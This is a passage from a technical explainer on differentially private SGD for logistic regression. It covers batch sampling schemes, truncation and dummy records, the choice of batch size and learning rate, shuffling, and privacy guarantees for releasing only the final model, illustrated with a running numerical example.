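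Most of this looseness comes from the proof. The exact advantage is close to mu/√(2π) when M is large, while the proven limit is at least ten times higher for sigma between 0.75 and 2. The proven limit also grows in proportion to the number of passes. For very long runs, van Dijk and Ertan show that E passes approach Gaussian differential privacy with

mu = √(E·(exp(1/sigma²) − 1)/M).

For ten passes of 100 steps with sigma = 1, this is 0.41, the same as the central-limit value for Poisson subsampling. The result has no explicit error bound for finite M, so it is useful for choosing a starting value but not for reporting a guarantee.

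### Cutting batches to a maximum size

Some software requires every batch to have the same size. Padding a small batch with blank records doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, but dropping records from an overfull batch can. Suppose a batch can hold 600 records and other people's records already fill it. Adding the target record then means removing another, which replaces one gradient in the sum with a different one, so the sum can change by 2C instead of C.

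*Scalable DP-SGD* adds the chance of overflow to delta, which works only if the maximum batch size is so high that overflow almost never happens. Ganesh (2025) points out in *Tighter Privacy Analysis for Truncated Poisson Sampling* that such a high maximum wastes computation. With a maximum of 700 in the running example, nearly 30% of each padded batch would be blank on average. A maximum of 600 is too low for this method, because the chance that at least one of the 1,000 batches overflows is about 0.6%, hundreds of times the target delta.

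Ganesh's analysis counts the doubled sensitivity only in the steps where it can occur. In each step, the other records either leave room for the target or fill the batch without it, and the probability of each case does not depend on the target. We can therefore assume the attacker knows which case applies, and the PLD for one step is a weighted average of the PLDs for sensitivities C and 2C. The analysis requires the dropped records to be chosen at random. Google's dp_accounting library includes the calculation.

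With a maximum of 600, the other records fill the batch in about seven steps out of a million, and the effect on epsilon is negligible. With a maximum of 550, they do so in 1.4% of steps, and the central-limit estimate of mu rises from 0.41 to 0.49. In the worst case, every step draws exactly 500 records, so the sensitivity always doubles. This has the same effect as halving sigma, and mu rises to about 2.3.

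Ganesh gives results for add/remove, zero-out and replacement adjacency. Under add/remove, the guarantee depends on the number of records, which is itself private. He therefore advises against combining this guarantee with those of other analyses of the same data.

### Random dummy records

Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2026), in *Counting on Dummies*, avoid the doubled sensitivity by adding a random number of dummy records with zero gradients before forming a batch. The trainer draws this number from a fixed, public distribution.

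The proof assumes that the attacker learns the total number of real and dummy records in each batch. For a given total, a batch without the target has one more dummy in the target's place. The same random cut keeps or drops the record in that place in both cases, so the sum changes by at most C. The total depends on whether the target is present, and the number of dummies is random to hide this.

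Masking requires few dummies. In tests with a million records, delta = 0.000001 and epsilon = 1 before masking, the best practical distribution raised epsilon by less than 1% once the expected number of dummies equaled the standard deviation of the batch size. The running example would need about 22 dummies per batch, which would make the batch about 4% larger. Feldman and colleagues did not test a dataset as small as the one in the example, so a trainer should check the figure with a privacy accountant.

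When batches had plenty of spare room, dummies and plain truncation gave almost the same epsilon. In one setting with sigma = 0.75, the epsilon for plain truncation climbed to about 15.5 as the share of real records in each batch rose. With dummies, epsilon stayed close to its value without truncation over most of the range. The dummy method also works with random allocation, for which no other analysis of truncation exists.

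Dummies are also useful when outsiders can see batch sizes, as in distributed training, where a server can count the messages it receives. The usual guarantees for Poisson subsampling and random allocation assume that these sizes stay secret. On a single computer, keeping them secret only requires leaving the actual batch sizes out of any published training log.

### Choosing a scheme for data in memory

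Most logistic regressions use datasets that fit in memory, where sampling random records is easy and varying batch sizes cause little trouble, so Poisson subsampling is a good default. Its accounting is tight and standard libraries support it. Random allocation with one new batch per pass is slightly better if the trainer is willing to use a newer accountant, and it is most attractive for short runs with a high epsilon. Truncation is worth considering only when the software requires a fixed batch size. The table gives batch sizes and uses per record for the running example, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

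| Scheme | Batch size | Uses per record | Accounting | Data in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 500 | 10 | Exact formula | Simple, but requires much more noise |
| Shuffling | 500 | 10 | Only the fixed-order guarantee is safe for most settings | Little reason to use it |
| Poisson subsampling | 500 ± 22 | 10 ± 3 | Tight PLD accounting in standard libraries | Good default |
| Truncated Poisson | Up to the chosen maximum, padded if necessary | 10 ± 3, or slightly fewer | PLD accounting in dp_accounting | Useful if code requires equal batches |
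| Random allocation | 500 ± 22 | 10 | Fast PLD accounting, or slow Monte Carlo | Slightly less noise than Poisson, newer software |

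## Choosing batch size, number of steps and learning rate

After choosing Poisson subsampling and a privacy target, the trainer still has to choose the batch size b, the number of steps T and the learning rate eta. These have to be chosen together because the accountant computes the noise multiplier from b and T, and the noise limits how large the learning rate can be.

### The 2013 experiments

Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate showed in 2013 that batch size strongly affects private training. They trained classifiers with epsilon = 1 on the handwritten digits of MNIST, reduced to 15 dimensions, and the network connection records of KDDCup99, reduced to 9. Each run made one pass through disjoint batches. With one record per batch, training failed to converge. Batches of 10 and 5 were enough to nearly match non-private training. Much larger batches did worse again when the learning rate was 1/√t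 in step t.

The size of the noise relative to the gradient explains most of this. The noise vector pointed in a random direction and had an average length of 2d/epsilon, which is 30 for MNIST. The trainer divided both the noise and the gradient sum by b. With b = 1, each update combined a gradient of length at most 1 with noise of average length 30. With b = 10, the average noise length fell to 3. That is still longer than any gradient, but the noise partly cancels over many steps because its direction is random, while the gradients keep pointing roughly the same way.

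Training made a single pass over disjoint batches, so the batch size had no effect on epsilon. Larger batches reduced the noise but left fewer steps. The learning rate at step t was 1/√t, and these rates add up to about 2√T over T steps, so 10,000 steps can move the weights about ten times as far as 100 steps. Once the noise is small enough, a larger batch only makes the model stop further from the optimum. A higher learning rate would have partly made up for the smaller number of steps.

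Using each record only once also limits the accuracy that can be proved. Bassily and colleagues note that the 2013 method cannot guarantee an average excess loss of lower order than 1/√n, which is about 0.0045 for 50,000 records. A guarantee of lower order requires repeated passes over the data.

### Two sources of noise in an update

The averaged gradient in a DP-SGD step is noisy because the batch is random and because the trainer adds noise for privacy. Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024), in *Subsampling is not Magic*, separate the two effects. With C = 1, the variance of one coordinate of the averaged gradient is

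(1 − q)/b · (average squared gradient coordinate) + (sigma/b)².

In the running example, no gradient is longer than 0.5 at w = 0. A gradient of that length, spread evenly over 20 coordinates, has a size of about 0.11 in each. Averaging over a batch of 500 gives sampling noise with a standard deviation of about 0.11/√500, or 0.005, per coordinate. The privacy noise has a standard deviation of 1/500 = 0.002, so most of the noise at the start of training comes from sampling.

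Changing b also changes the sigma needed to meet the privacy target. The next table shows the sigma given by the accounting formula for each b, with T fixed at 1,000 and mu at 0.41, the central-limit value for the running example. The last two columns give standard deviations per coordinate of the averaged gradient.

| Batch size | Passes | sigma | Sampling noise at w = 0 | Privacy noise, sigma/b |
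|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| 500 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.0050 | 0.0020 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 7.7 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| 50,000 (full batch) | 1,000 | 76 | 0 | 0.0015 |

The sigmas are central-limit approximations, and the one in the first row is the least reliable. With sigma = 0.44, the true epsilon would be close to 5, not 1.6. Batches of 50 need a sigma of nearly 0.6 to reach the running example's tight epsilon of 1.8. This raises the privacy noise to about 0.012, so small batches are even worse than the table shows.

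### Why the privacy noise levels off

Going from 50 to 500 records per batch cuts the privacy noise by more than a factor of four. Going from 500 to 50,000 cuts it by only a quarter. When sigma is well above 1, mu is close to q√T/sigma. Solving for sigma and dividing by b gives

sigma/b ≈ √T/(mu·n),

and the batch size has dropped out. Doubling the batch doubles the chance that it contains the target record, so the trainer has to double the noise, but the gradient sum also doubles. For 1,000 steps, the lower limit is 0.0015.

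Once sigma is below 1, it hardly falls as the batch shrinks, so the noise in the averaged gradient rises almost in proportion to 1/b. The central-limit formula also shows how far any setting is from the lower limit. The privacy noise exceeds it by a factor of

sigma·√(exp(1/sigma²) − 1),

which is 1.31 at sigma = 1 and 1.07 at sigma = 2. A larger batch than the one that brings sigma to about 2 therefore gains almost nothing on the privacy side. With 1,000 steps, that batch has about 1,200 records.

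Räisä and colleagues proved the levelling-off without using a central-limit approximation of the privacy loss. As T grows, keeping (epsilon, delta) fixed requires sigma to grow at least in proportion to √T. With that much noise, a sum that contains a given record with probability q is almost indistinguishable from one that always contains a fraction q of that record. The ratio sigma/q therefore approaches the sigma that full-batch training needs.

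They also computed the required noise with a tight accountant. In every setting they tried, sigma/q fell as q rose, and it came close to the full-batch value after fewer steps when epsilon was small. For a single step, they proved that larger batches reduce the noise if a certain condition holds. They could only check that condition numerically, but Kalinin proved it later in 2024.

They conclude that subsampling saves computation but does not improve accuracy. For a fixed number of steps, a larger batch reduces the sampling noise and never seems to increase the privacy noise. Full-batch training is the best choice if computation time doesn't matter, but with 1,000 steps in the running example, it takes 50 million gradient evaluations instead of 500,000.

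### Batch size with the number of passes fixed

Limited compute usually restricts training to a certain number of passes over the data, so a larger batch means fewer steps. In ordinary training, below a certain batch size, T steps with batches of B records give about the same result as B·T steps on single records. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) points out that this no longer holds with privacy noise.

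To compare runs with different numbers of steps, let S = eta·T be the sum of all learning rates. This determines how far a steady gradient can move the weights, so a run with fewer steps needs a higher learning rate. Independent noise grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Over a whole run, and ignoring any correction by later gradients, the privacy noise shifts each weight by about

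eta·√T·sigma/b = S·sigma/(b·√T).

If sigma is large, this becomes S/(mu·n), which depends on neither b nor T. The next table shows how close the running example comes to this limit with ten passes and mu again set to 0.41.

| Batch size | Steps | sigma | Privacy noise per step, sigma/b | Accumulated privacy noise (full batch = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.59 | 0.012 | 2.4 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.0020 | 1.3 |
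| 5,000 | 100 | 2.5 | 0.00050 | 1.04 |
| 50,000 | 10 | 7.7 | 0.00015 | 1 |

From the first row to the last, the accumulated noise falls by a factor of only 2.4, and most of that reduction comes before b = 500. The noise per step falls by a factor of almost 80, which makes large batches look far better than they are.

Large batches can also leave too few steps to converge. Suppose that half of the features' total squared length lies along one direction and the rest is spread evenly over the other 19. Near w = 0, the average loss then has curvature 1/8 along the first direction and 1/152 along each of the others. One step of gradient descent multiplies the error along a direction with curvature h by 1 − eta·h, so the error along the first direction diverges if the learning rate eta is above 16. At eta = 8, 58% of the initial error along the 19 flatter directions remains after ten full-batch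 steps, compared with less than 1% after a hundred steps with batches of 5,000.

Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, derived a rule of this kind from experiments. They fine-tuned pretrained image and text models for a fixed number of passes over the data, in one case eight passes over 87,002 photographs, and tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size. Moderate batches could outperform very large ones, especially on hard tasks. Their rule is to set a minimum number of steps, then take as many steps as possible without increasing the accumulated privacy noise.

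They also found that stricter privacy favors smaller batches, which seems backwards at first, since stricter privacy means more noise. The central-limit formula explains it. With E passes, sigma reaches 2 at a batch size of about

b ≈ 3.5·mu²·n/E,

and larger batches give up steps for almost no reduction in accumulated noise. In the running example, this is about 3,000 records, or 165 steps. Halving mu lowers it to about 760 records and allows 660 steps.

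These experiments used neural networks and an adaptive optimizer, so their batch sizes are a poor guide for logistic regression. The argument about accumulated noise still applies, because it depends only on the privacy accounting and the learning rate. Abadi and colleagues had earlier suggested using about √n records per batch, which would be 224 here. With ten passes, sigma would be 0.8 and the accumulated noise about 1.6 times the full-batch value. That is tolerable, but batches of 500 to 3,000 are better.

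### A bound that gives a learning rate

For convex losses, a short proof shows how the learning rate, the number of steps and the noise together limit the excess loss. Suppose that the trainer projects the weights onto a ball after each step, meaning that weights outside the ball move to its nearest point. Let w* be the best weights in the ball, R the distance from the initial weights to w*, and g the noisy averaged gradient. Before the projection, a step changes the squared distance to w* to

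|w − w*|² − 2·eta·g·(w − w*) + eta²·|g|².

The projection cannot increase this distance, as *Shuffle and Joint Differential Privacy for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) notes in restating the standard proof. On average, g equals the true gradient, and convexity makes the middle term at least 2·eta times the current excess loss. So each step either brings the weights closer to w* or starts from weights whose excess loss is already small. Adding up all T steps makes the intermediate distances cancel, which leaves

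average excess loss ≤ R²/(2·eta·T) + eta·G²/2,

where G² bounds the expected squared length of g. By convexity, the same bound holds for the average of the weights over the run. The first term is the cost of starting in the wrong place, and it falls as the learning rate rises. The second is the cost of noise, and it rises with the learning rate. They balance at eta = R/(G√T), where the bound is R·G/√T. A learning rate that is wrong by a factor of two raises the bound by only a quarter.

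With C = 1, G² is about 1 + d·(sigma/b)². Bassily and colleagues use the same expression multiplied by n², because they sum the losses instead of averaging them. In the running example, the privacy term d·(sigma/b)² is only 0.00008. With R = 5, the bound gives a learning rate of 0.16 and limits the excess loss to 0.16. This is a weak guarantee, since the loss at w = 0 is already 0.69.

More steps lower the bound, but they also require more privacy noise. Substituting √T/(mu·n) for sigma/b turns the bound into

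R·√(1/T + d/(mu·n)²).

As T grows, this approaches R√d/(mu·n), or about 0.001. The two terms under the root are equal at T = (mu·n)²/d, or about 21 million steps. This is why the 2014 algorithm needed a number of steps proportional to n².

Logistic regression doesn't need nearly so many. The proof above treats the whole length of the gradient as if it were noise, because it allows for losses with sharp corners, where the gradient stays long right up to the minimum. A smooth loss has no corners. For learning rates up to 4, the inverse of the largest possible curvature, a similar argument gives

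average excess loss ≤ R²/(2·eta·T) + eta·v,

where v is only the variance of the noisy gradient, summed over the coordinates. At the start of the running example, v is about 0.0006, compared with a G² of about 1.

If v never rises above its initial value, the bound after ten passes at the best permitted learning rate is about 0.006 for batches of 50, 0.005 for 500, 0.03 for 5,000 and 0.3 for full batches. The last two figures are high because the runs have too few steps, consistent with the rule of Rehn and colleagues. The bound holds even for the worst possible features, so the true loss with batches of 5,000 may be much lower.

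The bound also helps to choose the number of passes. For batches of 500 and an unchanged mu of 0.41:

| Passes | Steps | sigma | Learning rate | Bound on the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 4 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 7.7 | 0.16 | 0.0016 |

Increasing the number of passes from 10 to 100 is worthwhile for a model with only 20 weights, but another tenfold increase helps little. The extra passes help mainly by averaging out sampling noise, since the accumulated privacy noise is already close to its lower limit. The learning rate has to fall as the number of steps rises, so adding passes without lowering it may make the model worse.

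R is unknown in advance, and trying several learning rates on the private data uses privacy budget. A rough guess at R is often good enough, because the bound is flat around its minimum.

### Schedules for the learning rate

Many analyses use a learning rate proportional to 1/√t at step t, which can be set without knowing when training will stop. In private training, privacy accounting requires the number of steps before the run begins, so the trainer can use a constant rate chosen for that number.

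With an L2 penalty, the objective is strongly convex, and theory offers a faster schedule, eta = 1/(lambda·t). Bassily and colleagues use it to get an excess loss of order

G²·ln(T)/(lambda·T),

which falls with 1/T instead of 1/√T. The formula divides by lambda, however, and penalties in logistic regression are often tiny. With lambda = 0.001 and T = 1,000, it gives about 7, ten times the loss at w = 0.

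The schedule itself is also dangerous in this case. The first learning rate is 1/lambda = 1,000, so a gradient of length 0.5 moves the weights by 500, although the best weights may be only 5 away. Writing out the updates shows what happens to the noise. Without projection, the weights after T steps are exactly

w = −(1/(lambda·T)) · (sum of the noisy averaged gradients),

where the gradients exclude the penalty. The schedule averages the noise over all T steps and then divides it by lambda. In the running example, the noise in one averaged gradient has a typical length of 0.024. Averaging over 1,000 steps reduces this to 0.00076, and dividing by lambda = 0.001 raises it to 0.76. With lambda = 0.0001, it is 7.6, which is more than the distance to the best weights.

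Later gradients correct part of this error because the logistic loss has curvature. But the early steps can move the weights so far away that the loss there has almost no curvature, and later gradients then correct little of the error.

One remedy is to start the schedule later, with eta = 1/(lambda·(t + t₀)). With lambda = 0.001 and t₀ = 250, the learning rate starts at about 4 and falls to 0.8 after 1,000 steps. Projecting onto a ball also limits how far large early steps can move the weights, if the trainer can choose a radius without looking at the data. For very small lambda, ignoring the strong convexity and using a constant rate is simpler.

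### Averaging the weights

At a constant learning rate, the weights keep fluctuating around the optimum. *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* (Lin, Kolaczyk and colleagues, 2025) derives exactly how the loss changes during one pass of noisy SGD on linear regression with an L2 penalty. The loss has three parts: the loss of noiseless gradient descent, a part from sampling, and a part from privacy noise.

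The sampling part is proportional to the model's current prediction error, so it shrinks as the model improves, while the privacy part stays. A learning rate that works well in ordinary training can therefore be too high near the end of a private run. The result is for datasets with about as many features as records, so its numbers don't apply to the running example, but the division into three parts is still a useful guide.

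The size of the fluctuations follows from a quadratic approximation near the optimum. Consider one direction with curvature h, and let s be the standard deviation of the total gradient noise along it. A small constant learning rate eta adds about eta·s²/4 to the loss of the final weights. If the trainer instead averages the weights of the last K steps, the added loss is about

s²/(2·h·K),

provided that K is much larger than 1/(eta·h). The fluctuations around the optimum partly cancel in the average, and the learning rate no longer appears in the formula.

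In the earlier example with uneven features, h = 1/152 in 19 of the directions. With batches of 500, s is about 0.0054. At a learning rate of 4, the final weights have an added loss of about 0.00055 over these directions. Averaging the weights over the last 500 of 1,000 steps reduces this to about 0.00008, roughly a seventh. The gain would be much smaller at a learning rate of 0.8, because an error in the weights then takes about 190 steps to decay, so 500 steps contain few independent fluctuations.

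Averaging the weights across steps lets the trainer use a high learning rate, which reaches the optimum quickly, without making the final model less accurate. Averaging only the second half of the run works best, since the early weights are still far from the optimum. If the privacy accountant already covers every step, averaging is post-processing and causes no additional privacy loss. A guarantee that covers only the last weights may not hold for the average.

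Averaging the weights isn't necessary. The result that Bassily and colleagues rely on applies to the last weights, and its bound is worse than the one for averaged weights only by a factor of ln T. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Attia and colleagues, 2025) proves nearly the best possible rate for the last weights when the loss is smooth and convex. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of the run has much the same effect as averaging, but averaging is the better default because it takes one extra line of code and has no schedule to tune.

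### Does shuffling speed up training?

All the bounds so far assume independently sampled batches. Without privacy noise, shuffling the data can make training faster. Each record then appears exactly once per pass, so if the weights barely move during a pass, the sampling errors nearly cancel by its end. For T steps on n records, with one record per step, *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) quotes an error of order 1/T for independent sampling and n/T² for shuffling before every pass. After E passes, T = E·n, so shuffling improves the rate by a factor of E.

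That advantage appears only in long runs. For general smooth convex losses, the known guarantees for shuffling used to require a learning rate below about 1/(n·L), where L is the largest curvature of any one record's loss. In the running example, this is 0.00008. Liu (2026), in *Random Reshuffling for Smooth Convex Optimization*, removed the restriction by proving that the guarantee for reshuffling is never worse than the one for independent sampling at any learning rate below 2/L. Up to constants, the bound for reshuffling is

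R²/(eta·n·E) + min(1, eta·n·L)·eta·v*,

where v* is the average squared gradient length at the optimum. For independent sampling, the minimum is replaced by 1. Liu also proved nearly matching lower bounds, so the formula describes the true worst case.

At learning rates above 1/(n·L), the weights move too much during a pass for the errors to cancel, and the two bounds are the same. If each method uses its best learning rate, reshuffling has the better bound only after more than n·L²·R²/v* passes. With R = 5 and a v* of at most 0.25, that is at least 312,500 passes in the running example. Reshuffling may do better on real datasets than in the worst case, but theory gives little reason to expect a large gain within 10 or 100 passes.

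Privacy noise further weakens the case for shuffling. In 2019, *Amplifying Rényi Differential Privacy via Shuffling* left open whether training in a fixed cycle would stay as fast with noise added. The noise is drawn independently at every step, so it doesn't cancel over a pass, whatever the order of the records. Shuffled batches also require much more noise.

In the running example, shuffled batches need a sigma of about 6.9 to guarantee the same epsilon that Poisson subsampling guarantees with a sigma of 1. With b = 500, the privacy noise alone is then 0.014 per coordinate. Under Poisson subsampling, sampling and privacy noise together come to 0.0054, so shuffling would give noisier gradients even if it removed all the sampling noise.

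Jiang, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Shuffling in Private Gradient Based Optimization*, gave the first bound on the excess loss of private training with shuffled data. They analyze one record per step, keep the weights secret within each pass, and add up the privacy loss over the passes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound is

n^(−2/3) · (√d/epsilon)^(4/3),

compared with √d/(n·epsilon) for DP-SGD with independent sampling. For the running example with epsilon = 1.8, the bound for shuffling is about 50 times as high. The version published in August 2026, *Improving the Convergence of Private Shuffled Gradient Methods with Public Data*, reaches the same conclusion.

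This is an upper bound, so it does not prove that shuffling must be that much worse. The analysis also assumes a learning rate below about 1/(n·L), a restriction that Liu has since removed for training without noise. Extending Liu's proof to include privacy noise might close part of the gap, but it would not change the amount of noise that the privacy guarantee requires. Chua and colleagues had already found little difference in practice between the two orders at equal noise.

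Jiang and colleagues propose using public records for some of the steps in every pass. These steps help hide the private records used earlier in the pass, so less noise is required, but they pull the model away from the optimum if the public data come from a different population. In tests that included logistic regression on 2,013 criminal justice records with 11 features, mixing the two kinds of data within each pass worked better at low epsilon than shuffled training on private data alone. The tests did not include DP-SGD with independently sampled batches.

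If training has to use shuffled batches, large batches are better because they leave the required sigma unchanged. In the running example, a batch size of b = 5,000 gives privacy noise of 0.0014 in the averaged gradient, about the same as the combined noise under Poisson subsampling at that batch size. This leaves a hundred steps, which is enough for many logistic regressions, but not when the features have very uneven scales.

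## Releasing only the final model of a convex training run

Every epsilon so far is for an attacker who sees the noisy gradient sum from every step. A *last-iterate* or *hidden-state* guarantee applies when the trainer publishes only the final weights and keeps everything else secret. For a convex loss, this guarantee can be much stronger than the one from ordinary accounting, because later steps add noise without magnifying the differences left by earlier steps.

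The size of the gain depends on how the trainer forms batches. In the running example, releasing only the final model doesn't lower epsilon under Poisson subsampling unless the L2 penalty is strong. With batches in a fixed order, it lowers epsilon after ten passes with sigma = 1 from 18 to 4.6.

### Why a gradient step does not push two models apart

Take two models, w and w′, and apply the same gradient step to both. Their gradients differ by H(w − w′), where H is the average of the loss's second-derivative matrix along the straight line between them. After the step, the difference between the models is

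(I − eta·H)(w − w′).

Because the loss is convex and smooth, the eigenvalues of H lie between 0 and the smoothness constant beta. The step therefore multiplies the difference between the models, along each eigenvector of H, by a factor between 1 − eta·beta and 1. If eta is at most 2/beta, that factor lies between −1 and 1, so the distance between the models cannot grow.

For the logistic loss with feature vectors of length at most 1, beta is 1/4 and the limit on the learning rate is 8. At a learning rate of 12, the factor could be 1 − 12/4 = −2, and the step could double the distance. The limit is slightly lower under Poisson subsampling because the trainer divides by the expected batch size, which the actual batch can exceed. If a batch has 570 records when 500 are expected, the curvature can be as high as 0.285, which lowers the limit to about 7.

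Projecting two weight vectors onto a ball doesn't increase the distance between them either. Clipping is also harmless in binary logistic regression, because the clipped loss is still convex and no more curved than the original.

### How later noise hides an earlier difference

Suppose two runs are a distance Delta apart and use the same data from then on. Each step adds noise with standard deviation s to every weight. If the attacker saw the next model, telling the runs apart would be a (Delta/s)-GDP problem. How hard is it to tell them apart if the attacker sees only the model k steps later?

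Bok, Su and Altschuler (2024), in *Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy*, answer this with an imaginary third run. It starts at the second model and moves an extra Delta/k towards the first run at each step. Gradient steps never widen the gap, so k such moves are enough to close it. The noise partly hides each move, at a cost of Delta/(k·s) in mu. By the square-root rule, the k moves together cost

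mu = Delta/(s·√k).

A hundred steps therefore hide a difference ten times as well as one step does. *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (Feldman, Mironov and colleagues, 2018) first proved this in terms of Rényi divergence. The constant cannot be improved, because on a flat loss the gradients are zero and only the noise accumulates.

In DP-SGD, including one record in a batch moves the weights by at most eta·C/b, and the noise has standard deviation eta·sigma·C/b, so eta, C and b cancel in their ratio. For a record that takes part once, mu is 1/(sigma·√k), where k is the number of noise additions from the record's own step through the last step.

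With sigma = 1 and a single pass of 100 batches, a record in the first batch has mu = 0.1 and epsilon = 0.34. A record in the last batch has mu = 1 and epsilon = 4.4, the same as with ordinary accounting. These guarantees hold even if the order of the records is public, whereas Poisson subsampling protects a record only if which batches contain it stays secret.

A guarantee has to cover everyone, so the records in the last batch determine the reported epsilon. Feldman and colleagues suggest two ways to improve the privacy of those records. One is to stop after a random number of steps. For n steps with one record each, this reduces the Rényi divergence to roughly ln(n)/n times that of a single step. However, the theorem requires noise of at least √(2·alpha·(alpha − 1)) times the Lipschitz constant. At alpha = 8 that is 10.6 times, and the running example falls short because its sigma is only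 1.

The other way is to finish training on public records, which need no protection. With m public records from the same population, the error from privacy noise falls by a factor of about √m. For smooth enough convex losses, the number of public records needed to make this error comparable to ordinary sampling error is roughly the number of features.

### The plateau on a bounded domain

The 2018 bound still grows without limit as the number of passes increases. Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, removed that growth for convex losses by keeping the weights in a set of diameter D, such as a ball of radius D/2. The models from two runs can then be at most D apart, however long the runs last.

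The proof looks only at the last k steps and splits their noise into two independent parts. One part hides the old gap of at most D, which becomes easier as k grows. The other part protects the gradients in those k steps, which becomes harder as k grows. The two costs balance when k is about

D·n/(L·eta),

where L is the Lipschitz constant. Up to a constant factor, the privacy loss stops growing at that point.

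The threshold is roughly the number of steps after which one record could have moved the model across the whole domain. One record changes the average gradient by about L/n, so it moves the model by about eta·L/n per step and could cross the domain in D·n/(L·eta) steps. Altschuler and Talwar also prove a matching lower bound, using two random walks on an interval, one with a slight drift, so a better proof could not make the plateau start much earlier for convex losses in general.

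In the running example, with D = 10 and a learning rate of 1, the plateau comes after about 500,000 steps, or 5,000 passes. A learning rate of 8 brings it down to 62,500 steps. The batch size makes no difference. A run of 1,000 steps gains nothing: even if all its noise went into hiding a gap of 10, the formula above would give

mu = 10/(0.002·√1,000) ≈ 158.

The best available epsilon is still the 1.8 from ordinary accounting.

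The theorem's constants need care too. Its short form requires a noise multiplier above 8√2, or about 11.3, so it doesn't apply at sigma = 1. The paper's appendix gives a numerical version for any sigma. For full-batch training, Bok and colleagues prove a plateau at about

mu = (2/s)·√(L·D/(eta·n)),

where s is now the standard deviation of the noise in the averaged gradient and L is the most that replacing or zeroing out one record can change its gradient. This beats ordinary accounting only after 4·D·n/(eta·L) steps. With zero-out adjacency and a learning rate of 1, that is two million steps.

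Adding enough noise for an unlimited run raises the loss much more than a run of limited length needs to. For mu = 0.5 and a learning rate of 1, s has to be 0.057, 28 times the privacy noise in the running example. By the approximation in the previous section, this noise adds about eta·s²/4 to the loss in each of the 20 directions, or 0.016 in total. In a run of limited length, privacy noise can add only around 0.001. Changing the learning rate doesn't help, since fixing mu also fixes eta·s². Lowering the rate during training weakens the guarantee, because with a rate proportional to 1/√t, the Rényi bound keeps growing in proportion to √T after the threshold.

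### An L2 penalty brings the plateau forward

An L2 penalty does more than stop the models from moving apart. For learning rates up to about 4, each step multiplies their distance by at most

c = 1 − eta·lambda,

so the effect of an old gradient fades geometrically. The privacy loss then levels off after a number of steps proportional to 1/(eta·lambda), apart from a logarithmic factor. Altschuler and Talwar proved this, as did Ye and Shokri (2022), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)*, by a different method. The weights no longer need a bounded domain.

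For full-batch training, Bok and colleagues found the exact answer. The final model is as private as if the attacker had seen only

(1 − c^T)/(1 + c^T) · (1 + c)/(1 − c)

of the T noisy gradients. For a long run, this is close to 2/(eta·lambda). No better bound is possible for strongly convex losses in general.

The next table applies the formula to 1,000 full-batch steps with sigma = 76, which have an epsilon of 1.6 under ordinary accounting. The last column gives the most the penalty can add to the average loss if the best weights have length 5.

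| lambda | Learning rate | Steps that count | epsilon | Steps that count in an unlimited run | Most the penalty can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any up to 8 | 1,000 | 1.6 | no limit | 0 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 924 | 1.6 | 1,999 | 0.0125 |
| 0.001 | 4 | 481 | 1.1 | 499 | 0.0125 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 199 | 0.67 | 199 | 0.125 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 49 | 0.31 | 49 | 0.125 |

A high learning rate helps privacy here because the influence of earlier updates fades faster. But a penalty of lambda = 0.01 may reduce accuracy far more than the privacy noise would have, so it makes little sense to raise lambda just for a better epsilon. If a strong penalty is already justified for other reasons, epsilon improves with no further loss of accuracy.

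The gain is smaller with Poisson subsampling. With lambda = 0.01, a learning rate of 4, sigma = 1 and a domain of diameter 10, 1% of the noise variance is enough to hide the gap left by earlier steps if the last 280 steps are counted in full. Rényi accounting then gives an epsilon of about 1.5, compared with 2.1 when all 1,000 steps are counted. After 10,000 steps, epsilon would still be about 1.5, while ordinary accounting would give about 6. With lambda = 0.001, more than 2,000 steps would have to be counted, so a 1,000-step run again gains nothing.

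This calculation does not apply to fixed-size batches drawn at random, where the target takes another record's place. For this case, Bok and colleagues prove a theorem that doubles the sensitivity in the sampled steps. The sensitivity is already 2C under replacement adjacency, so doubling it gives a noise multiplier of 1 the same effect as 0.25, and the resulting bound is useless for the running example. Bok and colleagues conjecture that a better bound holds.

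### Fixed-order batches gain the most

With batches in a fixed order, a record that has just taken part stays out of training until the next pass. If there are S batches per pass, the noise from S steps hides each use of the record before the next one. Each earlier use therefore adds only 1/S as much to mu² as it would if the attacker saw every update. Only the last use may count in full. After E passes,

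mu = √(1 + (E − 1)/S)/sigma.

This is the limit of Bok and colleagues' bound for cyclic batches as the penalty goes to zero. It requires a convex, smooth loss and a learning rate of at most 8, but does not require a penalty or a bounded domain. The table compares it with ordinary accounting for sigma = 1 and 100 batches per pass.

| Passes | Fixed order, all updates visible | Fixed order, only the final model | Poisson subsampling, all updates visible |
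|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 18 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 92 | 6.6 | about 6 |

After roughly 140 passes at this noise level, the fixed order has a better guarantee than Poisson subsampling, according to the central-limit formula for the latter. With much larger sigma, the fixed order's guarantee is always weaker, but the two remain close in long runs.

A trainer who can't use Poisson subsampling can add much less noise by releasing only the final model. To guarantee an epsilon of 1.8 after ten passes, fixed-order batches need a sigma of 6.9 if every update is visible, but about 2.3 if the trainer publishes just the final model. Twenty extra steps on public records would lower epsilon at sigma = 1 from 4.6 to 1.4, which is lower than Poisson subsampling gives without those steps. The trainer can reuse the same few hundred public records in every extra step, although the steps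 pull the model towards the public data.

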